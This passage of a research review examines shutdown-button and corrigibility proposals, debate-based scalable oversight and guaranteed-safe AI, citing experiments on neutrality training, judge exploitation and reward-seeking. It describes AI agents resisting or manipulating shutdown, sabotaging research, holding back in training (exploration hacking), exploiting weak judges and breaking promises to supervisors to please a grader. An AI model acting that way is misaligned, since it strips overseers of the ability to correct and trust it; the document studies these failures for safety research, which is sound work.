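Even if the mathematics worked, the designers would still have to define the set Press. In a real system, a press is a chain of events. A person decides to stop the machine, a finger moves, a switch closes, a signal travels down a wire and a program reads it. If the designers define a press as the program's reading, a fault or a hacker can produce one that nobody intended. If they define it as the person's decision, the machine has to work out what the person decided, which again means interpreting human behaviour. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* replaces the button with a shutdown request. That is closer to how someone would stop a chatbot, but the designers then have to specify whose requests count and what wording is enough.

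It is also unclear whether a press should count if the agent manipulated someone into it. The model treats all presses alike, including those by the small arm. Excluding every press that the agent caused would exclude too much. If the factory agent poisons a river and the managers stop it, its conduct caused the press, but this is the kind of press that most needs to count. The designers would have to distinguish presses made in response to the agent's harmful conduct from those it manipulated people into making. They would also have to deal with managers who never press the button because the agent talked them out of it.

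"Shut down" is no simpler to define. A program on one computer can save its state and turn off the power, but an agent constructing a building might endanger people nearby if it let go of heavy machinery at once. If it has to take down what it has built, parts of the agent must keep running for hours or days. The function S must also cover any copies and successors, or the original could switch itself off while they keep running. Soares and colleagues assume that the programmers have a suitable S, which they call an unrealistic assumption.

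The shutdown button also has to be kept working. Arbital's *Utility indifference* aims for an AI that wants to preserve its switch even if it can modify itself. An indifferent agent won't put any resources into preserving it, as the crane example shows, and *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* found that a naive version may even bypass the button. Telling the agent to preserve the button no matter what would create a different problem, since it might waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

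### Agents that don't mind how long they run

The philosopher Elliott Thornley tries to do without the correction term. *The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) proves three theorems suggesting that agents satisfying some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. Making an agent indifferent between a short run and a long run is a fragile solution, because if the long run becomes even slightly better, the agent prefers it and has a reason to resist shutdown.

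This follows if the agent's preferences are complete, which roughly means that any tie between two options breaks as soon as one of them improves. With incomplete preferences, the agent can still lack a preference between the two options after one improves. For example, someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint chocolate chip, yet always choose mint chocolate chip over plain mint.

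*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes agents with "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories" (POST), where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. Such an agent can prefer one ten-minute trajectory to another, but it never has a preference between a ten-minute trajectory and an hour-long one, however good either becomes. Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it reliably chooses X, and it lacks a preference if it chooses at random.

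An agent that chose at random whether to resist shutdown would be useless. Thornley answers that capable agents in the real world always choose between gambles that give every possible running time some chance, never a definite running time. He adds the condition that an agent with no preference among some set of outcomes won't give anything up to change their odds. For example, someone who likes all the flavours on a prize wheel equally won't bribe the ice-cream seller to bias it. It follows that the agent won't give anything up to change how long it is likely to run, a property Thornley calls Neutrality.

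In his example, an agent wants only paperclips and has to decide whether to resist shutdown:

| | If it runs for one step | If it runs for two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist shutdown. A neutral agent compares its options separately for each length of time it might run. Allowing shutdown gives it 1 paperclip rather than 0 at one length and 3 rather than 2 at the other, so it allows shutdown. It does this even though the designers haven't given it good values or a correct prior, and nobody has to calculate a compensating reward.

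The argument assumes that resisting shutdown takes time and energy the agent could otherwise use to make paperclips, which Thornley thinks is almost always true. But the agent might build a paperclip factory on top of the button because the site is convenient, so Thornley suggests having several independent ways to stop it. A harder case is an agent that treats surviving an attempted shutdown as evidence of its own power, and so expects to make more paperclips if it resists and survives. Neutrality alone doesn't rule out resistance in this case, although Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into it.

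Neutral agents can also be reckless. Suppose an agent can earn its user $1 honestly or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running at the next step. Shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works honestly, so on average the user gets $100 from honesty and $3 from theft. The neutral agent steals, because theft brings in a dollar more for any given length of time the agent runs. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and retrain it to dislike stealing, and that they get as many attempts as they need. This is reasonable for a theft that people notice and can put right, but not for an irreversible mistake.

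Managing the news also remains a problem. A neutral agent may build a robot in advance that will resist shutdown if a coin lands heads. Thornley calculates that, in his example, a one-dollar cost for the robot is enough to deter the agent, and he expects such preparations to take few resources and be easy to see. He acknowledges that POST doesn't guarantee that the agent's creations will be neutral, but points out that exact copies would be, and that it would be difficult to alter a copy's preferences without damaging its abilities.

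The definition of shutdown matters here as well. Thornley suggests defining it as the receipt of a specific signal, so that a rubbish-collecting robot will still take care not to be hit by a car. Under this definition, a crash is not a shutdown, so avoiding one doesn't change the length of the run. But pulling out the power cable without sending the signal would not be a shutdown either, so the robot could have a reason to stop anyone who tried.

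### Training for neutrality

Designers train this behaviour by having an agent play the same game many times without remembering how long its earlier runs were. The agent gets less reward the more often it repeats a length, so it does best by choosing lengths at random and performing as well as it can within each one.

*Towards shutdownable agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents that collect coins on a grid, where a button delays shutdown. In new grids, the agents chose lengths fairly evenly. They also collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for their chosen length than conventionally trained agents did, depending on the training algorithm. The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that random choices may keep the agents from learning the training grids too closely.

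They then fine-tuned two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written choices between good and bad runs of different lengths. Before training, Qwen picked a long run 99.5% of the time. Afterward, it did so 49% of the time and almost never picked a bad run of either length.

A more demanding test let the models give up some score to make a longer run more likely. This trade raised the expected score but lowered the score for any given length, as resisting does in the paperclip example. Training had not included such choices, but it lowered the average probability of making the trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of questions on which the trade was the most likely answer fell from over half to less than 1% for both. In an earlier experiment with a smaller Llama model, training cut the rate of influencing a human overseer from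 91% to 47%.

These results support Thornley's prediction that neutrality about definite lengths carries over to gambles. But a truly neutral agent would never accept a lower score to influence shutdown, and people could not rely on a model that chooses resistance 30% of the time. The models were also only answering questions about scores, so the test can't show what they would do if they had a real opportunity to avoid shutdown. Llama sometimes overgeneralised and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so didn't lower its score or raised it for every length.

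Cullen and colleagues raise the objection that training an agent to be robustly neutral may be as hard as training it to have the right values, in which case neutrality would be a poor safeguard. This is the objection that matters most to whether the proposal only relocates the difficulty. Thornley thinks neutrality should be easier to train, because the length of a run is easy to observe and therefore easy to reward correctly. That is plausible, but Cullen and colleagues have not yet compared how hard the two are to train.

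*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, by the philosopher David Thorstad, objects that this training can make an agent less useful. Suppose a game lasts two moves, or five if the agent presses a button that delays the end. An agent trained this way will choose between the two lengths at random, even if the longer game offers far more coins. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness doesn't count this loss, because it compares runs only with others of the same length.

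Thorstad also questions whether the problem is as hard as the theorems suggest. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. An emphatic request to shut down is evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, and an agent that cares at all about people should take that into account. He argues that an agent that doesn't always do what people want is still far from one that would ignore such a warning and cause a catastrophe. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the theorems alone show that advanced AI will resist shutdown. As a plan for safety, though, it still relies on the agent's beliefs and values, and people want a button partly in case those are wrong. Tests of current models don't settle the question, since some models have evaded shutdown but clearer instructions have often prevented it.

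### Two subagents with opposite beliefs

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, John Wentworth and David Lorell divide the agent into two subagents. One pursues the normal goal and plans as if the button will stay unpressed, while the other pursues the shutdown goal and plans as if it will be pressed. Both assume that nothing anyone does can change whether the button is pressed. If either vetoes an action, the agent falls back on a default.

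Neither subagent has a reason to interfere with the button, because each assumes the button's state is already settled in its favour. For the same reason, both want the agent to read the button accurately. They should also agree to build only successors that respond to it, since the shutdown subagent can veto a machine that would pursue the normal goal regardless. The small arm offers no advantage either. The normal subagent assumes that the button will stay unpressed without any cause, so building an arm doesn't make heads more likely.

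In theory, the design avoids both failures of utility indifference and needs no correction term. It depends on subagents that plan with beliefs the designers know to be false. One commenter pointed out that the whole agent would bet heavily that the button's state has nothing to do with whether a human presses it, and would lose money to anyone who knew better. A reply suggested adding a third subagent with accurate beliefs to place the bets, but nobody could say whether this would bring back the incentive to interfere.

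The veto also depends on a suitable default. Doing nothing is the obvious choice because it is fairly harmless, but if it fully satisfies the shutdown subagent's goal, the subagent will veto everything else and the agent will never do any work. Designers therefore need a shutdown goal that some useful plans can serve better than inaction does.

Wentworth and Lorell's proposal also needs a rule for how the two subagents bargain. *Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* tests a standard rule, which picks the plan with the highest product of the subagents' utilities. If the shutdown subagent assigns zero utility to disobedience, the product is also zero, so the agent obeys the button. But the product usually differs depending on whether the button is pressed, which again gives the agent a reason to cause or prevent a press. The post shows that a veto over disobedience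 is not enough by itself, but it doesn't claim to refute Wentworth and Lorell, because it leaves out the subagents' special beliefs.

### Putting corrigibility first

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) ranks five goals instead of balancing two. In order, they are deferring to people, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, limiting side effects and doing the agent's task. Nayebi sets the weights so that no amount of success at the task can make up for a failure on a higher goal. Such an agent would not leave out the cranes' stopping code to save 0.01, as long as its definition of an accessible switch covers cranes.

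Nayebi's guarantee extends to agents that create other agents, and it allows for small errors in the five goals when a machine has learned them from data, an advantage over a proof that needs every function to be exact. But someone still has to show that the errors are small in situations unlike the training data, where a definition of truthfulness or side effects is most likely to go wrong. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible.

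Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would give an AI no goal except corrigibility. In an October 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Harms argues that an AI that wants to cure cancer has a reason to resist anyone who tries to stop it, even if it has also learned to accept correction. An AI that wants only to be corrigible has no such conflict. It would obey its operators, report problems without being asked, and avoid large side effects. Harms also relies on the basin of attraction that Gillen disputes, and hopes that an AI that is 90% corrigible would help people fix the other 10%.

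The designers no longer have to combine a task with a button, but they must train an AI to have a single, fairly subtle goal. Harms calls the plan "extremely dangerous" and would prefer companies to stop racing towards superintelligence. A corrigible AI has to understand that it may be flawed, and an AI with a small stray goal could use this understanding to hide the flaw. A perfectly corrigible AI would also help a bad operator commit atrocities.

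At the time of the interview, Harms knew of no one working full time on corrigibility and of no experiments on his idea. He suggested training models for corrigibility alone. He also suggested asking people to judge short scenarios to see whether they agree on what corrigible behaviour is; if they disagree, the plan lacks a clear target.

### The valet and the billionaire

*The limits of corrigibility* (Armstrong, 2018) gives a reason to expect disagreement. Armstrong imagines a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, wants to look through the family albums before deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The valet could sway the decision by putting flattering photographs of one grandnephew on top. It seems better to select the photographs fairly, or according to what the billionaire says he cares about.

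Suppose the billionaire says he cares only about kindness, but the valet knows he also values flattery. It is not obvious whether the valet should coax him into admitting this or choose photographs as if he had. Or suppose the billionaire is becoming senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but misremembers what he was like then. It is unclear which version of him should be in control. If he asks the valet to teach him what makes a good charity, almost any honest lesson will shape his values.

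Forbidding methods such as threats and lies won't help if an AI can talk anyone into anything without them. Armstrong concludes that the designers must judge the AI by comparing where the person ends up with where they ought to have ended up. That comparison requires most of an account of human values, and an AI that had such an account could act on it directly. He still thinks weaker forms of corrigibility are useful while people work out the rest.

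In a reply, Christiano proposed asking the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it wants to make him believe X, he can tell it to stop. If it hides its purpose, further questions should expose inconsistencies unless it keeps up an elaborate set of lies, and such lying would be a much clearer failure than subtle persuasion. Armstrong answered that true statements can also mislead. For example, the valet could say that he is helping his employer write the best possible will, as instructed.

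Another reader thought that corrigibility depends on motives. It is fine for the valet to steer the billionaire towards charities with low administrative costs because he has noticed that the billionaire is frugal, but not because such charities are easier for the valet to assess. This explains the difference between guidance and manipulation quite well, but designers would need a way to detect an AI's motives.

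A third commenter imagined an AI that has no hidden motive but gives too much weight to certain moral arguments. It could answer every question honestly and still lead its user to a false conclusion, and the user would no longer want to be corrected. Christiano accepted that the AI should serve the user's current wishes, which can shift, and that doing so would not rule out moral error. He regards helping people the way they want to be helped as a separate and more urgent problem.

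Armstrong's argument is strongest against a general adviser and weaker against a simple stop command, because obeying "stop" doesn't require a theory of what the person giving the command ought to value. The argument applies to a shutdown button mainly because the person who might press the button gets information from the machine.

### The button and the three questions

Recognising a stop signal and measuring how long an agent has run are both far easier than describing human values. This makes Thornley's proposal a promising reduction of the problem, if training for neutrality proves easier than training for good values. The other requirements for a shutdown button are harder to get right. Whether a shutdown is safe depends on what the machine was doing at the time, and whether the machine is manipulating people depends on what counts as fair influence.

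The proposals differ most in how they handle small errors. Under utility indifference, an agent will give up control of its cranes to save just 0.01. Neutrality seems to tolerate more error, because Thornley's argument applies even if the agent doesn't choose run lengths in exactly equal proportions. But the argument requires that the agent never give anything up to get a longer run, and the trained models still sometimes did.

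Engineers can check the wiring by pressing the button and count how often a model chooses each length. It is much harder to test whether an agent would leave the button alone if it had a good chance of disabling it unnoticed. Several independent shutdown mechanisms would protect against broken wires and badly placed factories, but not against an agent that sets out to disable them all. Someone also has to decide to press the button, so the factory's managers still have to recognise trouble when most of what they know about the factory comes from the agent.

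## Proposals that rely on a trustworthy human judge

A shutdown button is of little use unless somebody recognises trouble in time, and training depends on human judgement in the same way. People, or models that imitate them, decide which answers to reward, and once a system knows more than they do, they may reward answers that only look right. Scalable oversight covers methods that let people judge work they could not evaluate unaided. One of the best known is debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a weaker judge decides which is right, and training rewards the winner.

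Debate is based on the idea that refuting a lie should be easier than telling a convincing one. If so, a debater that lies will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and both will learn to be honest. The judge doesn't have to solve the original problem, but does have to settle whatever small disagreement the debaters end up with.

### From a large question to a small one

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a large change to a piece of software. One AI system, the proposer, has written the code, and a second, the critic, looks for mistakes in it. The debate might go like this:

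1. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input.
2. The proposer goes through the function step by step to show that the value is right.
3. The critic disputes a single step, which relies on a software library, and claims that the library works differently.
4. The proposer cites the library's documentation.
5. The critic replies that the live system runs a different version from the one in the documentation.
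6. The judge looks up the version and decides who is right.

The judge can assess the function the critic attacks without understanding the rest of the code. Nobody has checked the other functions for the judge, but the critic had a strong incentive to attack the weakest one. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) compares a debate to a game of Go. A single game covers a tiny fraction of the possible moves, but if both players are strong, the result is evidence about which moves were best.

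### What the proofs assume

The 2018 proposal included a mathematical model in which the judge can carry out only a fairly short calculation, while the debaters have unlimited computing power and always play perfectly. Such a judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if solving them would take an astronomical amount of time. If the debaters can also cross-examine each other, the judge can settle any problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs may be too long for anyone to write out.

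Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of a debate the judge has to read. The proposer writes down the result of every step in a calculation, and the critic points to one step that it says is wrong. The judge reads the critic's pointer, the result of that step and the two earlier results it depends on. For a calculation with m steps, this takes at most

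log₂(m) + 3

bits. The judge reads about 23 bits to check a million steps and about 33 to check a billion. The same trick works on the judge's own calculations, so a judge who reads this little can still settle anything that a debate can settle at all.

These results need an honest debater that never misses the winning reply and a judge who is always right about the final small step. Even a judge who gets 99% of small steps right may be much less than 99% reliable in a debate, because a dishonest debater will steer towards the other 1%.

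### A flaw that neither side can find

Real debaters do miss replies. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), describe tests in which people both debated and judged. They fixed several problems with the rules. But a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for these "obfuscated arguments".

Suppose the debate is about whether a certain 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that a number isn't prime without revealing its divisors, so both debaters know the truth. The dishonest proposer claims that the number is prime, splits the possible divisors into ten ranges, and claims that none of the ranges contains a divisor. At least one of these ten claims is false, but the critic has to say which. Whichever range it picks, the proposer splits that range into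 ten more. To win, the critic would have to narrow the ranges down to an actual divisor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that for numbers this large.

In this case the critic could show the judge the quick test, if the rules allowed it. That won't work when the critic's doubt rests on something the judge can't check, such as a feel for a subject learned from millions of examples.

Obfuscated arguments leave the judge without a good rule for picking a winner. If critics lose whenever they can't point to the flaw, dishonest proposers will win with long, tangled arguments. But if the judge rejects every argument long enough to hide a flaw, honest proposers will lose too.

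### Writing everything out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. In this version, the honest debater needs only a moderate amount of computation, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited power, and the judge has to consult human judgment only a few times.

In exchange, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. For the software example, the proposer would have to document why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long to produce, even when the AI system's own reasoning is short. The debaters could avoid most of the writing by breaking the argument into parts and exploring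 only a few of them, but that would make obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

Prover-estimator debate keeps the shortcut and gives the critic an easier job. The proposer, called the "prover", breaks its claim into subclaims. The critic, called the "estimator", gives the probability that each subclaim is true and doesn't have to find a flaw. The prover then picks a subclaim, states whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low, and breaks that subclaim down too. The prover earns a reward for correctly predicting how the estimator's probabilities will conflict from one round to the next. In the last round, human judgment replaces the next set of probabilities.

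Suppose the prover's claim rests on ten subclaims, one is false, and neither side can tell which. The estimator gives each subclaim a 10% chance of being false. The prover will probably pick a true one, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw among ten subclaims again in the next round, the estimator is off by about 1 point. Hiding a flaw therefore gains the prover very little. An honest prover that can tell its subclaims are true does better, because it can reliably identify the ones the estimator underrates.

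Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest prover can win this game against any estimator if it can answer all its own subclaims and its argument is stable. They also proved that for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that wins on average with a comparable amount of computation.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts cause only limited doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε, where ρ is fairly small. Suppose two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is that most studies do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn this, so ρ is 4. If each study has a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 20% chance. A mathematical proof with 100 essential steps has a ρ of 100, so a 1% doubt about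 each step could be enough to make it unreliable.

If an honest prover has only an unstable argument, it loses and its true answer is thrown away. This makes the method less useful but doesn't let false answers through, which is better than the original debate, where an obfuscated argument could win. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest sending mathematical subclaims to a computer proof checker and keeping debate for messier evidence. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post about AI-run alignment research, objects that debate still has no good way to combine correlated pieces of evidence.

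In practice, the prover can use only a few subclaims per round, because the bound on the estimator's size grows more than eightfold with each one added. The proof also constructs the estimator by a procedure nobody could run, because each step needs the true answers. It shows that a good enough estimator exists, but not that ordinary training will find it.

The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found and corrected the error and joined the paper as authors. As with ARC's estimation problem, stating the theorem precisely made the error easier to find.

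### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, sketched one based on debate to find out what else such an argument would need.

The proposal is set in a hypothetical AI company that uses a slightly superhuman agent for AI research. The main danger is that the agent sabotages the work, for example by reporting false results. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing work that would take people one or two weeks. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. Another copy of the system answers researchers' questions but can't run code, and would need a separate safety case.

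The argument has four main claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a set limit while the agent is in use, because its training continues.
4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

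The first claim fails if the agent holds back. It might never try a certain counterargument during training, to keep people from learning of it, and training can't reinforce a move the agent never makes. Buhl and colleagues call this exploration hacking. To rule it out, developers need "exploration guarantees", meaning evidence that the agent isn't passing up large rewards. One idea is to freeze one debater, train the other for longer and see whether the frozen one starts to lose. Nobody yet knows how to get a robust guarantee, but Buhl and colleagues prefer this problem to detecting whether an AI is scheming, because it is easier to define.

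To support the second claim, Buhl and colleagues compare debate with an ideal process in which debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and people judge each line of argument to its end. That would take far too much work, so debate is supposed to reach the same answers by following a single line. This requires a form of debate without obfuscated arguments, which prover-estimator debate is meant to provide. The claim also requires the ideal process to reach the right answers, and they list several ways it could fail. A debater might use a term in different senses in different branches of the argument, and no judge would see both. Some truths, such as whether a research idea is promising, may be hard to defend by argument. The people whose judgments feed into the process may also share a bias. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts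 of the case, even though they exclude questions about values.

The third and fourth claims work only when the stakes are low. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions between resets and 0.1% of them are bad. That makes about 10 bad actions, which is tolerable if effective sabotage would take 100. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent uses every error to do as much harm as possible. Even under this assumption, the calculation fails if a single action could be catastrophic or if the agent can coordinate its errors across resets. They think the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems, although careful developers might meet it for earlier systems that do important safety research.

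Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can currently make a strong argument for alignment on this basis. They leave the evidence blank for two of the supporting claims, including the claim that the ideal process is stable.

The sketch divides alignment into parts and leaves most of them unsolved. It doesn't claim otherwise, so it is an honest account of where the difficulty would go and not a case of relocation. It also makes it harder to hide a difficulty by moving it between components, because whatever one component lacks has to appear as a named claim somewhere else. Some of the parts are clearly better problems than the original, since mathematicians can work on obfuscated arguments and have already made progress. But finding a suitable human judge is no easier than before, even though Buhl and colleagues have described what the judge must be like.

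### When people are wrong about the same things

Random mistakes by judges matter less than systematic ones, because training averages over many debates. If 101 judges who each pick the right side 57.6% of the time voted independently, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if a particular argument fools 60% of people, adding judges makes the wrong verdict more likely.

Irving suggested a partial remedy in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025). Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. The critic may then overrule the human answers to any questions it chooses, up to that fraction. The proposer can win only if its argument would survive that many errors, wherever they fell. An argument that depends on a single human judgment would usually fail this test, while one with several independent lines of support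 might pass.

Irving explains that the rule depends on which questions are counted. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters may ask very strange questions, and nearly all of those could fall within that 1%. Measuring errors on the questions that debates produce would avoid this problem, but someone would then have to show that people are reliable on those questions too.

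A reader asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. One suggestion was that more experts with more time can sometimes give better answers, which helps to estimate how often ordinary judges are wrong. The other was to raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task, then lower it a little. The respondent admitted that this "isn't amazing". It would produce a value for ε but no evidence that human judges are that accurate.

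### Experiments with human and AI judges

Tests of debate have had mixed results, which Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) review in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. In 2022, Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. The next year, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than hearing from a single adviser when the debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and colleagues, 2024) used a similar arrangement with AI debaters and science-fiction stories, and found that debate helped weaker judges and that people judged better than AI models. But in 2024 Kenton and colleagues found that when no text was hidden from the judge, debate no longer consistently beat a judge who answered alone.

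A judge who can't see the text gains a lot from debaters who quote it. That gain is weak evidence about whether a judge can follow reasoning that is too hard for them, as scalable oversight requires. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues raise another doubt in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and concluded that the human judges probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

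In Carro and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for a true statement and another for a false one about one of ten little-known subjects in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words, and nobody had a hidden text. The judges chose a statement before and after reading the debate. Across all its conditions, the study had 507 human participants, about half of whom started with a false belief about the general subject.

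| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gains for people and GPT-5.2 were statistically significant, as was Gemma's loss, but the changes for Claude and Gemini were not. People who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one of the two statements, fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Weighting votes by each person's confidence gave the best results, a rise from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after.

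Most of the AI models probably knew the facts already, so they had less to learn from a debate than people did. To make the comparison fairer, Carro and colleagues also instructed AI judges to hold true or false beliefs. Debate then improved some models, but it pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards the belief it was given. It went from 91% to 93% when given true beliefs, and from 13% to 8% when given false ones. It may have been following its instructions rather than weighing the arguments.

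This is encouraging evidence that debate can correct people's mistakes. But random guessing would be right half the time, so 57.6% is far from the low error rate that a safety case needs. The questions were also simple, and no domain expert had checked the statements. The AI judges did less well, which is a problem for debate as a training method because training requires a huge number of debates and developers can't afford a human judge for each one. Buhl and colleagues assume that a model will stand in for the human judge most of the time.

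In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of strong debaters and weaker judges on programming and logic problems to find out when AI judges do benefit from debate. For three pairs, a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In these pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs, where it had no such advantage and the judges checked far less once they had its opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on a judge.

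### Training against a judge

These experiments mostly used debaters that had not trained against the judge. Training is a harder test, because it rewards whatever persuades.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Without a critic, the model soon learned to exploit the judge, and its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. With a critic, the judge remained about as reliable as at the start for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when the researchers rewarded it for matching the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but it lasted, which matters more on tasks where nobody can measure accuracy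 and stop training at the best moment.

In early runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every debate, because the judge was biased towards long answers. They solved this by limiting criticisms to 150 words. They think that players trained with debate will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them, and they acknowledge that a word limit can also stop the critic from explaining itself properly. This exploit was easy to notice because the critic won so often, but developers could detect a subtler one only by checking the judge's decisions against an answer key. Kenton and colleagues had an answer key, but developers will lack one on the tasks where they most need debate.

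A model may also learn to aim for the judge's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, while the other's reversed the two preferences. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

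| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version gave much more weight to what the grader wanted. On 14 other programming tests, the models also sided with the grader more as training went on, though the trend was stronger on some tests than others. Their choices between other parties, such as users and developers, changed comparatively little. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate of broken promises, so they may also have made honesty more prominent in general.

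None of these models was a debater, but the result matters for debate. Buhl and colleagues' argument requires only that the agent plays to win in a game that honest players win, so the agent need not value honesty. A model that cares only about the grader would suffice as long as the judge is right. But it gives people no protection when the judge is wrong, and there is no reason to expect it to stay honest once nobody is judging. The safety case therefore requires training to continue for as long as the agent is in use. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that even a correct verdict does not limit what else a debate conveys to the judge.

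### The judge and the three questions

Looking up a version number is much easier than reviewing a large program, so debate can usefully reduce some questions to easier ones. It may not reduce every important question to a check that simple. A dispute about whether a research plan is promising may end in a smaller question of the same kind, and the judge will then need most of the expertise that debate was supposed to replace.

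Debate tolerates some errors well. Random mistakes average out over many debates, and prover-estimator debate rejects arguments that small errors in their parts could overturn. A consistent bias is much more dangerous, even if it seems minor. A preference for long answers would do little harm in an ordinary reader, but in a judge it let a trained critic win almost every debate.

Developers can test a judge by comparing its verdicts with known answers in mathematics and programming, and in other fields with the verdicts of experts who have more time. The debaters in these tests need to have trained against that judge, because untrained ones won't have found its weaknesses. The test is least informative for questions that no expert can answer, where a judge that has learned to recognise the truth could give the same verdicts as one that debaters have learned to fool.

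## Proofs of safety that rely on a model of the world

A mathematical proof doesn't depend on a judge's good sense, because a short computer program can check every step. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed giving AI systems safety guarantees of this kind. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark are among the 17 authors. The approach has three components:

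- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier shows that the system meets the specification within the model. It may prove that a violation is impossible, or put an upper limit on its probability.

Dalrymple and colleagues think testing alone can't justify enough confidence in powerful systems. ChatGPT's developers tested it for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI to bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Under their proposal, the AI itself can remain a black box, because a verifier can check its outputs before they take effect.

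### A valid proof and a collision

Suppose the specification for a self-driving car is that it never hits an obstacle. In the world model, the car takes half a second to react, its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, and obstacles never appear less than 20 metres ahead. At a speed of v metres per second, the stopping distance is

0.5v + v²/(2 × 5).

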